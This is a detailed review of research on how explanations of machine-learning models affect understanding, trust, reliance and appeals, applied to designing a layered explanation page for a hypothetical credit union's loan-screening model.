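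| 97% | Genuine | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Genuine | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Genuine | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

People reported at least as much trust in every version of the more accurate program as in any version of a less accurate one. Explanations never raised trust and sometimes lowered it. The researchers suspect that people expected human-like reasons and found the highlighted words strange.

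With the 97% accurate program, people who saw genuine explanations reported less trust than people who saw none, yet were far more likely to follow it into an error (36% against 6%). Anyone who looked only at the questionnaire would have thought that the explanations had made people more cautious. The behavioural result is uncertain, because the program made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to follow one. With roughly 32 people in each version, the difference is about ten people. Papenmeier and colleagues say the measure needs further testing.

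Participants could also see how accurate the program was, since almost anyone can tell whether a tweet is offensive. Nobody at the credit union can see whether a prediction of default was right until months or years later. Readers of its page will therefore learn the model's accuracy only if the credit union publishes it, which is a reason to put the figure near the top.

Experts may also trust a model because its explanation agrees with what they already believe. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed chest X-rays to 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Each X-ray came with the regions that had supposedly influenced a model and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully this explanation reflected the model. The researchers had invented the regions and the scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

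Doctors recommended models whose highlighted regions matched their medical knowledge, whatever the score. Students, who couldn't judge the X-rays, tended to go by the score, although this result was less consistent. The same pattern appeared when the researchers taught only the students to tell male butterflies from female ones, which made the students the experts. These were small groups, but the finding is worrying for the credit union. If its page lists missed payments and heavy debts as important inputs, experienced loan officers will agree with it, and their trust may rise because the list sounds right, even if the page describes the model badly.

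Understanding doesn't always raise trust, either. In the experiment on biased models, people who understood more trusted less, and in Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment, better comprehension left trust unchanged. Defenders of explanation pages can reasonably reply that calibrated trust should work this way, since readers who discover that a model is bad ought to trust it less. But this reply replaces the claim that understanding raises trust with the claim that it brings trust closer to the level the model warrants, which a questionnaire alone can't show.

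### The objection that trust doesn't need understanding

Some philosophers think the argument starts from a mistaken idea of trust. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Their example of trust without understanding is paracetamol, which millions of people take and trust although scientists still don't fully know how it relieves pain. People trust it because it has been through clinical trials and because they believe that drug regulators care about patients' safety.

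Understanding an algorithm isn't enough to make people trust it. In one thought experiment, a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs weighs all the accepted medical factors properly but also reduces a patient's chances if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

Babic and colleagues conclude that people should ask whether a model's decisions are justifiable, rather than whether someone can explain them. They compare this to an appeals court, which examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what actually motivated the judge. On their most promising account, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. If it is also reliable, people can trust it without understanding it. For the credit union, this would mean publishing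 how the forest performed on loans left out of its training data, who checked it, and why the directors think using it is fair to members.

The paracetamol example shows that trust without understanding can be reasonable, and most readers of the credit union's page will probably be in that position. But such trust depends on strong institutions. A new drug has to pass trials before an independent regulator will approve it, whereas a small lender may have tested its model only on its own records. If nobody outside the lender has checked the model, members have less reason to trust it, and their own understanding matters more.

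The sports car example can also support explanation pages. Understanding lowers trust in that case because it reveals an indefensible rule, and people who didn't understand the algorithm would have kept trusting it. The credit union's forest may have a similar flaw, because it uses the branch that granted the loan. Members can object to this only if the page shows that the model uses it.

The objection is weaker against general pages than against explanations of single decisions. Babic and colleagues mainly criticise methods that imitate a complicated model with a simpler one near a single case, which they compare to laying a straight line against a curve, where it can fit well at one point but not everywhere. The statement that 500 trees vote is true of every application, so it isn't that kind of imitation, although it gives less detail about any one application.

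### Whether trust leads to better decisions

Even if a page raises trust, the decisions people make with the model may not improve. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers tried explanations and other aids to help people follow a model only when it was right. Seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one, and six no explicit effect.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same gap between understanding and use. The people who could best work out what the apartment model would predict did not follow its predictions more closely than others did. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, such as overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, a layout odd enough to raise doubts. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself.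 On the credit union's page, an officer might similarly be so busy following the votes of the trees that they miss an obvious typing error in the applicant's income.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this problem using a language model's answers. They gave high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The AI's answer was right for four problems and wrong for four, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different beside the answer. The table restates the results as over-reliance and under-reliance.

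| Shown with the AI's answer | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.6% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it is right | 26.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 25.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 34.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 32.3% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

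Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning increase "false trust", but their figures don't fit that conclusion well. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. That share can fall while over-reliance rises if people also accept many more right answers, as happened with the one-sided argument. In the invented credit union case, both measures rise, with the share of followed outputs that are wrong going from 10 in 70 (14%) to 16 in 88 (18%).

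The pessimistic summary is too strong. Only the one-sided argument led to more over-reliance than showing no explanation, and the difference of about four answers in every hundred is too small to mean much in groups of this size. All four kinds of explanation helped people accept more right answers, and overall judgments improved slightly.

The group that saw arguments for and against accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw no explanation. The credit union wants this pattern because it means people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But participants rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the two-sided one in 72%, so a company that chose the most popular version would have picked the one with the most over-reliance.

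The researchers deliberately used a model that was right half the time, which is much worse than anything a lender would use. When a model is nearly always right, people who accept all its answers do well, so an experiment can't show whether they are paying attention. The credit union's real officers would have a more accurate model, so they would look better than these participants even if they were no more careful.

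*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments whose results differed by task. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing piece of a pattern. They answered alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, then again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

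In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups worked on ten similar puzzles, four of which the AI got wrong. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability the AI gave each possible answer corrected 37.5%. The researchers first concluded that explanations seriously weaken people's ability to catch errors, but in the revised version of their paper they say these differences were not statistically significant. The revision is sensible, because each figure comes from only 20 students with four errors each, and the first version printed identical test results for accuracy and error correction, which was probably a mistake.

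The third experiment suggested the opposite. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, again with an AI that got six of them right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | AI errors corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
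| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the language model's explanations, students accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They scored 72.5%, when the AI alone would have scored 60%. People helped by a model rarely do better than the model alone. So explanations can improve decisions, and the sceptical reading of this research is also too simple.

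Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suited the logic questions because the task is verbal. A student can read an argument and check whether each step follows, but turning sentences back into shapes is hard. They add that the AI systems, explanations and probabilities differed between the two tasks, so no single cause is clear.

In lending, a loan officer can check whether the missed payments on file were real or a bank's error, but can't check whether the applicant will default. Explanations that point officers to something they can check seem likely to help, while those that only make the model sound sensible probably won't. The credit union could test this by repeating its trial with 100 past applications after each change to the page and measuring both fractions rather than trust.

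### When an explanation discourages appeals

Applicants don't decide whether to follow the model, only whether to accept the result. For them, the equivalent of over-reliance is accepting a wrong decision, which an explanation can make more likely.

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes research from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults were asked to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, roughly what an explanation page offers. Another read how the AI had reached its recommendation, which is closer to a letter about one decision. A third group got no explanation.

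Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the specific one. The general explanation discouraged appeals almost as much as the specific one, even though it contained nothing about the person's own case.

The press release presents this as good news for the courts, and it may be, because a person who understands why they lost can avoid the time and expense of a hopeless appeal. But the release reports no comparison between right and wrong rulings, so it can't show whether the people who gave up were right to. Participants were also only imagining a ruling, and someone who has really lost a court case or been refused a loan may be harder to placate.

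Suppose the credit union refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them by mistake, and half of each group would normally ask for a review. If the page lowers that share to 40% in both groups, total requests fall from 50 to 40, and requests from wrongly refused applicants fall from 10 to 8. The manager sees fewer complaints and higher trust scores, but two more people lose a loan they should have had. A good page would reduce requests from the 80 applicants who were correctly refused and increase them from the 20 who were not.

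The reason the explanations worked makes this more worrying. According to the press release, the feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same mechanism. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports that, among 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, those who felt the court had treated them fairly trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. This is a correlation, and people who were content with their sentence may have remembered the hearing more kindly. Still, if people accept decisions largely because they feel respected, a courteous page with almost no information might reduce appeals as much as an honest one.

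The same concerns about fairness seem to arise with loans. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of decisions made by algorithms. People seemed to apply the same ideas of justice they apply to human decision-makers, and the researchers found that there may be no single best way to explain such decisions. So the credit union can't count on solving the problem by picking the right style of explanation.

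Understanding a model can give applicants what they need to object to a decision. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know what the system is for and how the organisation uses it, as well as how it processes their data. For example, an applicant who knows that the model only sends applications to a loan officer can ask what the officer looked at.

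People also need somewhere to send their objections. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of people whose posts had been removed by online platforms. Of those surveyed, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the 245 said they didn't know how to appeal or didn't expect a reply, so counting appeals would have made them look satisfied.

The credit union should therefore put the link for requesting a review beside the explanation, along with the share of past reviews that changed the result. It should also have an officer re-examine a random sample of refused applications every few months, including those of people who never complained. Without that sample, if requests fall, it can't tell whether applicants now understand good decisions or have stopped questioning bad ones.

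## Layers and optional links

An applicant who wants to know why their loan is under review and an auditor who wants test results need different amounts of text. The credit union can serve both with one page built in layers, which takes less work than writing two. A layer is a level of detail that the reader can stop at or go beyond. The loan page might open with about ten lines of text, followed by a panel that unfolds when the reader clicks "How we tested the model", with a link at the end of the panel to the full test report.

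Progressive disclosure means showing the essentials first and further detail only on request. A page can also have layers without hiding anything, as when a newspaper article puts the main facts at the top and the background below. With progressive disclosure, readers who don't ask for more may never learn what the page left out of view.

Unlike layering, shortening a text removes material for every reader, but it can work very well. Carroll (1987) describes two experiments in which he and his colleagues compared the Minimal Manual, a brief guide to a computer system, with a commercial self-instruction manual. Learners progressed more efficiently with the Minimal Manual. But it was also better designed. It trained people to recognise and recover from errors and helped them divide their attention between page and screen. The opening text of a layered page needs the same care, since many readers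 will see nothing else.

### From office software to explanations

Progressive disclosure became known through the Xerox Star, an office computer that went on sale in 1981. Every object in a Star document had a "property sheet" listing its settings, which stayed hidden until the user asked for it. In an account reproduced in GUIdebook's *The Xerox Star*, the designers explain that most users only needed to see an object's style and perhaps change it, and that showing everything would have overwhelmed them. Apple had a similar aim for its Lisa computer. *Inventing the Lisa User Interface* (Perkins, 1997) quotes an early requirement that the more sophisticated features be unobtrusive until people needed them.

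In the classic 1984 experiment, *Training wheels in a user interface*, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM took a commercial word processor and blocked the functions that most often got beginners into trouble. Beginners who used the restricted version learned substantially faster and did better on a comprehension test. The comparison group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the restricted version made impossible.

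The argument for layers is that people have limited attention and different needs. *Progressive Disclosure* (Nielsen, 2026) applies Hick's law, a finding from the 1950s that the time people take to choose among *n* equally likely options grows with log₂(*n* + 1). Going from 30 options to 3 cuts that logarithm from about 5 to 2, or by 60%. People who need a hidden option have to click to reach it.

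This reasoning is sound for software but applies only partly to explanations. Someone who wants wider margins knows that a word processor must have a setting for them and looks for it. An applicant who doesn't know that the model uses the branch as an input has no reason to open a panel about it. The 1984 experiment also blocked functions entirely, with no way to reveal them on request, so it shows that removing distractions helps beginners in their first hours but provides little evidence about whether people open a closed panel.

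### When people want more detail

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied how much explanation people want from a working system. Their E-meter was a web page that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. Its model had learned a weight for each of 600 words and added up the weights of the words it recognised. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word as the user typed, to show what was moving the gauge.

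The researchers analysed the answers of 74 people recruited online. Before trying either version, participants expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (an average rating of 4.57 against 4.24). Each person then tried each version by writing at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 the plain gauge, and participants trusted the two versions about equally.

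Some people had understandable reasons for liking the plain gauge. Thirteen found the colours distracting, although a standard questionnaire on mental workload found no difference between the versions. One said the colours would have bothered him less if he could have switched them on and off. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge wrongly believed that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same model, which looked only at single words. The colours also exposed errors that the gauge hid. One participant had used "isolated" for his most negative thought, saw the program mark the word as unimportant, and could not overlook the error.

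An even split is a good reason to use layers, because any fixed amount of detail would have displeased half the users. But it does little to justify leaving out detail that corrects a false belief. Springer and Whittaker conclude that people may benefit from simple feedback that hides possible errors at first, while they form a rough idea of how the system works. Hiding errors does little harm in a mood gauge, as the researchers acknowledge, but possible errors in a loan model are among the things an applicant most needs to know about.

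In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students as they used the E-meter. Half saw the coloured words while typing, and the others saw them afterwards by clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". Several wanted only the few strongest words. Some wrongly decided that the system had made a mistake. They were puzzled that the model treated "I" as slightly negative, although earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" with low mood. Others assumed that the gauge showed the ratio of positive to negative words and were confused when a mostly green text got a negative rating. One of them looked harder and worked out that a single word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones.

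Another student clicked the button, saw all the coloured words, and asked whether he could click again for bullet points on why the system worked as it did. Springer and Whittaker based their proposal on that exchange. The page would first show only the rating. Successive clicks would show a one-sentence explanation, the few most influential words, the remaining words, and finally the data and the model. The design is appealing, but they didn't test it. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for a system that classifies patients' reviews, and also leaves evaluation for later.

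Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested brief and detailed explanations of an AI system's training data with 32 participants, presenting them either all at once or through progressive disclosure. Participants preferred the detailed explanations, which increased their workload but also their trust, perceived understanding and sense that the system was fair. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the workload, although it made people feel that they had learned more.

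*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a project page about this experiment, reports that people who got the detail in stages had a workload comparable to that of people who got a summary, and that users preferred summaries. The abstract of the published paper contradicts both statements and is the better guide. But only about eight people saw each of the four versions, which is too few to settle the matter.

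If the published result holds, layers don't make detail any easier for readers who open it. They save effort for readers who stop early, and whether that helps those readers depends on what they have read by then.

### How complete and how accurate

A writer can simplify an explanation by leaving things out or by replacing what really happens with something simpler. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested these separately in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), using two terms borrowed from logic. An explanation is complete to the extent that it describes all of the system, and sound to the extent that what it states is true.

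Their song recommender resembled the credit union's forest. For each participant, it built 100 decision trees from data on other people's listening and recommended songs that most of the trees predicted the participant would like. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs. With each song, they got paper sheets about the system, and a researcher asked them why they thought it had picked that song.

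| Version | How the sheets explained the choice of song | How much of the rest they covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | All of it | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and mostly high trust |
| Complete but not sound | One rule about a single feature, such as loudness | All of it | Second-best average understanding, but the three lowest trust ratings |
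| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | Part of it | Most scores near the bottom |
| Sound but not complete | A sample of the real trees | The least | Some of the worst scores |

People who got the fullest explanations understood the system best, and only people in that group correctly described how it chose songs. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overload people. Participants with complete explanations also thought them more worth the effort. People who got the drastically simplified version noticed that the sheets repeatedly gave loudness as the reason, and stopped believing them.

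With four or five people in each group, one unusually attentive person could change the ranking. Participants also had a researcher beside them for up to two hours, so they had much more reason to work through a complicated sheet than someone reading a lender's website. The result shows that lay readers can cope with a full explanation when they spend time on it, but not that they will spend that time.

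Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce soundness before completeness when users find full explanations too much trouble. The credit union shouldn't follow this advice, because an explanation can leave out detail without being false. "We flag people who have missed payments" is short, but some people with missed payments aren't flagged and some without them are. "500 trees vote, and a loan officer looks at the application if more than half vote 'default'" leaves out how the trees were built, but it is true. An opening text can therefore be sound and still cover every stage, with a line each on the past loans, the vote, the officer's review and the model's errors. The layers below can go deeper into each one.

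The study also recorded which sheets people used. They consulted the sheet about the current song for almost every recommendation, but rarely looked at the two general sheets, which listed the inputs and showed how the whole system worked. People may have stopped looking at the general sheets because these stayed the same, while the song sheets changed each time. Half of the people who referred to the sheet on the whole system described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet, but this may be because the most curious participants were the ones who picked it up.

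Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting with a concrete case and offering the general account on request. For the credit union, this means the letter about an applicant's own loan should link to the explanation page, because the applicant will read the letter first.

Every participant, in every version, at some point assumed that the system used something it had no access to, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of the inputs. One participant, who had already read the list several times, asked whether the computer considered the lyrics, then read it again and decided that it probably didn't. A credit union member who worries that the model uses their postcode may likewise read the whole list and still not be sure. If the model doesn't use postcodes, the opening text could state this.

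### Whether a medium amount is best

Designers often cite Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) for the view that a medium amount of information earns the most trust. Students on a large online course graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to receive one of three messages with their grade. The first gave the grade in a single sentence. The second added a paragraph on how and why the algorithm adjusted it. The third also listed the individual grades from the student's peers and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Students then answered four questions about fairness, accuracy, trust and their own understanding, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

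| Message | Students whose grade was clearly lower than they expected | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, trust was higher with the explanation of the procedure but lower again with the individual grades. Kizilcec found no effect among the others. He concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

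That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The study divided 103 people among six cells and tested three amounts of information, which are too few to show a curve. The fullest message also added a different kind of information, the individual grades. A student who learns that one classmate gave a much lower grade than the rest has a new and perhaps good reason to be annoyed. A page that left out the individual grades would keep that student's trust by hiding the grounds for a complaint.

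The wording of the medium message is another reason to doubt that students trusted the system because they understood it. They read that the adjustment used "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few of them can have understood. They may have been reassured by the plainer statement that the system corrected for harsh graders, or by the technical tone. Refused applicants are in the same position as the disappointed students, and a paragraph about procedure will probably calm some of them. But a general explanation can also discourage people from appealing, so the credit union shouldn't choose the length of its page to maximize trust.

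### What each extra line costs

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how much time extra detail takes to read. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants saw an alien's circumstances, a set of if-then rules and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In the experiments on length, the rules ran to 2, 6 or 10 lines. The researchers recruited 600 people for six experiments and analysed the results from the 452 who had passed the practice questions.

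Each additional line added about 3.8 seconds to the time people took with the meals and 3.3 seconds with the medicines. It also lowered their rating of the explanation by almost 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Going from 2 lines to 10 would therefore add roughly half a minute and lower the rating by about a point and a half. Accuracy fell only slightly as explanations got longer, and most of the other changes the researchers made to the rules had no reliable effect on accuracy.

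Participants stayed accurate because they were paid to get the answers right and had already shown that they could. Someone reading the credit union's page on a lunch break can leave, so extra length probably drives some readers away from a real page, whereas in an experiment it adds reading time. The lines in the experiment were also rules that people had to apply, which takes longer than reading ordinary sentences, so 3.5 seconds is only a rough figure for a line of an explanation page.

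Narayanan and colleagues also compared two ways of introducing a new concept. Some rules gave it a name on a separate line and then used the name, while others spelled out its meaning wherever it was needed. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the meaning was part of the rule, and they liked that version better, although the researchers had expected the separate definition to be quicker. On the loan page, then, "missed payments (any instalment more than 30 days late)" is probably better than a link to a glossary.

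### Links as the last layer

A link to another document is the layer that takes the most effort to use, because the reader has to notice it, guess what is behind it, leave the page and start a new text. Nielsen recommends no more than two levels, and estimates that each additional level halves the chance that people will discover what it contains. He presents both this figure and his rule that people should be able to do about 80% of their tasks without opening anything as estimates, not measurements. Readers would need at least four clicks to reach the data and the model in Springer and Whittaker's sequence of explanations, so very few would get that far if Nielsen is even roughly right.

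A link's label should begin with what the link leads to because, as Nielsen points out, people who scan a page judge a link by its first word or two. A loan officer can decide whether to click from a label like "Test results for 2026", but not from "More information". A good label can also be a question that a puzzled user might well ask, like the button in the E-meter interviews. The credit union could use questions its members send in, such as "Why does my branch matter?" or "Can I get a person to check this?"

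Readers also have to decide whether to follow each link, even if they follow none. Under Hick's law, the time people take to choose among n options increases linearly with log₂(n + 1), so going from 3 links to 15 would double that term, from 2 to 4. This probably overstates the problem, because people can ignore a link without weighing it against all the others. The complaints about coloured words better describe the experience of reading a paragraph full of links, which repeatedly distract the reader from the text. Putting a few links at the end of a section avoids this, and readers who have just finished the section can better judge whether to read more.

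A link may affect readers' opinion of the page even if they never open it. Kizilcec suggests that offering people the option to find out more could build trust, but he didn't test this. Springer and Whittaker cite two related experiments. In one, an animation that only simulated transparency could make people overconfident in a system, even when the system made mistakes. In the other, people given news feed controls that did nothing were more satisfied with the feed. Both effects resemble that of a placebic explanation, and an unopened link might work the same way. A member who sees "Read our independent test report" may feel reassured that somebody has checked the model, whatever the report contains.

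That reassurance is reasonable if the report is good and someone competent has read it. The credit union could measure the effect by showing the page with the link to some visitors and without it to others, then comparing how much each group trusts the model. If the link raises trust even among people who never click it, the credit union should take particular care that the report supports what the link implies.

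### Who learns of a limitation

Suppose 1,000 people read the opening text of the loan page in a year. Of these, 120 open the panel, and 20 of the 120 follow the link to the test report. The credit union has discovered that the trees penalize people who apply at one branch today for that branch's careless lending in past years, and it has to decide where to disclose this. Of the 1,000 readers, 100 have applied at that branch.

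| Where the sentence is | Readers who can see it | Affected applicants who can see it | Affected applicants who can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening text | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Panel | 120 | 12 | 88 |
| Linked report | 20 | 2 | 98 |

In all three cases, the credit union could truthfully say that it had published the limitation. But if the sentence were in the report, 98 of the 100 people it concerns would never see it.

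The table assumes that affected applicants open the panel as often as everyone else. That is realistic here, because they don't know they are affected until they read the sentence. Even if they were five times as likely to open the panel, 40 of the 100 would still miss the sentence. The figures are upper limits, since some people who have the sentence in front of them will skim past it.

Moving the sentence into the opening text adds reading time, which the timing experiment can help to estimate. The 880 readers who would not have opened the panel each spend about 3.5 seconds on the extra line, or 51 minutes in total. In return, 88 more affected applicants can learn of the problem, one for every 35 seconds of added reading. In general, the added reading time per affected applicant is the time it takes to read the line divided by the share of readers it concerns, here 3.5 ÷ 0.1. Thirty-five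 seconds is very little for information that could lead someone to ask for a review and get a loan.

Perhaps one reader in 1,000 is an auditor who needs to know how many inputs each tree could choose from at each question. Putting that number in the opening text would take up 3,500 seconds, almost an hour, of other people's time, and the auditor would have found it in the report anyway. The calculation is crude, since it simply adds up the seconds and ignores readers who give up on a longer page, but it shows why "publish everything at the top" and "keep it short" are both bad rules.

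A fact has to be in the opening text if it could change what a reader does and the reader would not know to look for it. For the credit union, the opening text has to say that a model is involved, how often its flags are wrong, what the problem with the branch is, and that the number of votes isn't the chance of default. It also has to explain how to ask for a review, because people who don't know that they can ask won't search for the form. Facts that readers know they want can go in a clearly labeled panel or link, where those readers will find them.

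Nielsen similarly says that software should show price, requirements, risks and privacy terms on the first level, before the user commits. He calls it deception when a shop reveals a delivery fee at the last step of a purchase. But he also advises designers of AI systems to give the answer first and "disclose the error bars on request". For a credit decision, that advice conflicts with his rule, because the error rate is one of the risks.

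A page that opens with its weaknesses may look incomplete. In Xuan and colleagues' Explanation Navigator experiment, people rated a chart as less detailed when the chatbot stated its limits. But the rating recovered when the chatbot then supplied the missing information, and people considered this version more useful than the one that only stated limits. The credit union could therefore follow the sentence about the branch with a link labelled "How we correct for this", as long as there is a correction to describe.

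The linked report is still worth publishing for 20 readers, because some of them may examine it on everyone's behalf, as the BritainThinks participants expected journalists and researchers to do. If one of the 20 is a local reporter who finds that the branch's applicants get flagged twice as often as others, many of the remaining 980 will hear about it. This only works if someone qualified opens the report, and a small lender can't assume that anyone will.

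### Layers in public guidance

The best-known official example of layering is the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has a short record with a long one behind it. The BritainThinks study shaped this two-tier design. It suits people like the study's participants, who expected to look up an algorithm only if something went wrong.

The standard doesn't follow the placement rule above. Its template asks for a tool's risks, and what the public body has done about them, in the detailed tier, so a resident who reads only the short tier could learn what a tool is for without learning how it might go wrong. This arrangement keeps the public tier brief and lets specialists find the risks of every tool in the same place. But a person who doesn't know that a tool can make a particular mistake may not notice when it happens, and so may never look up the risks. Public bodies could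 fix this without changing the form by adding the most important risk to the plain description.

In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, published joint guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions that also recommends layers. The guidance distinguishes several kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and how well the system performs. It advises organisations to give people the kinds that matter most in their situation first and make the others available to anyone who wants them. These layers separate topics, whereas the UK standard's two tiers separate levels of detail on the same tool.

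Sorting by topic suits the credit union's letters, because an applicant who has just been refused wants the reasons first. It is riskier for the explanation page, because if the credit union decided that performance mattered less to applicants than reasons, it could follow the guidance and still leave the error rate in a panel that 880 of 1,000 readers never open. The guidance isn't legally binding, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed the UK's rules on automated decisions, so a lender that relies on the 2020 text should check it against the newer law.

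## The plain-language description of how the model works

The few lines at the top of the loan page have to include some account of how the model works. It can be a white-box description, which covers the steps inside the model, or a black-box description, which covers only which inputs lead to which outputs. For the credit union's forest, the two might look like this.

| Kind | Text on the page | What a reader still can't work out |
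|---|---|---|
| White-box | "Our model is a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree asks yes-or-no questions about an application, then votes 'repay' or 'default'. If more than half vote 'default', a loan officer reviews the application." | Which facts matter, in which direction, and how often the model is wrong |
| Black-box | "The model uses your income, debts, missed payments, loan size and branch. Missed payments and heavy debts usually make a review more likely. In a test on 100 past applications, the model was right about 80." | How the model gets from those facts to a result, and who the exceptions to "usually" are |

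Someone could understand the white-box text and still not know whether the model is likely to flag their application. The black-box text is more useful for that, but it leaves out conditions. In the single tree from the start of this report, the question about debts came up only for borrowers who had missed a payment. A borrower with heavy debts and a clean record would read the black-box text as a warning, although debts made no difference to that tree's prediction for them. A forest contains thousands of such conditions, too many for a short summary to list.

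### A direct comparison

Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of description in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), on people who mostly knew little about algorithms. Their model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Two of the researchers graded 100 invented applicants by hand. A learning procedure used those grades to set a weight for each of 15 facts about an applicant, such as test scores, and the model added up the weighted facts to reach a decision.

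The researchers recruited 202 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of the 199 who passed an attention check. One group saw only a list of the 15 facts. The other groups saw applicants' details with the model's decisions, in one of four versions. The white-box versions included a bar chart showing how much each fact contributed to the total and the cut-offs between decisions, which the black-box versions left out. In the interactive versions, people could change an applicant's details and see the effect on the decision. In the static versions, they could only browse a fixed set of applicants.

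Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which group the model would put an applicant in, or which of two changes would help an applicant more. In three questions, the researchers hid the names of the facts involved so that nobody could answer from general beliefs about what universities like. Participants earned a bonus for right answers.

| Version | Right answers (of 12) | Own rating of understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
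|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

The white-box chart added about one correct answer, and interaction added about two. The researchers write that all four versions beat the list of facts, but their estimates support this for only three. The static black-box version added about half a correct answer, too little to distinguish from zero.

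Participants who saw the chart scored better than those who didn't, but they did not rate their understanding significantly higher. The researchers suspect that the chart made people aware of how complicated the model was. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. Participants with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right, but neither education nor technical experience changed which version worked best.

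Trust hardly changed. In written comments, some participants objected to a machine deciding about admissions at all, and understanding the machine better gave them no reason to change their minds. Others wanted to argue their case to a person. The hidden facts also bothered people, and one complained that the "mystery variables" carried a lot of weight. The credit union's page would have the same problem if it listed "other information" among the inputs.

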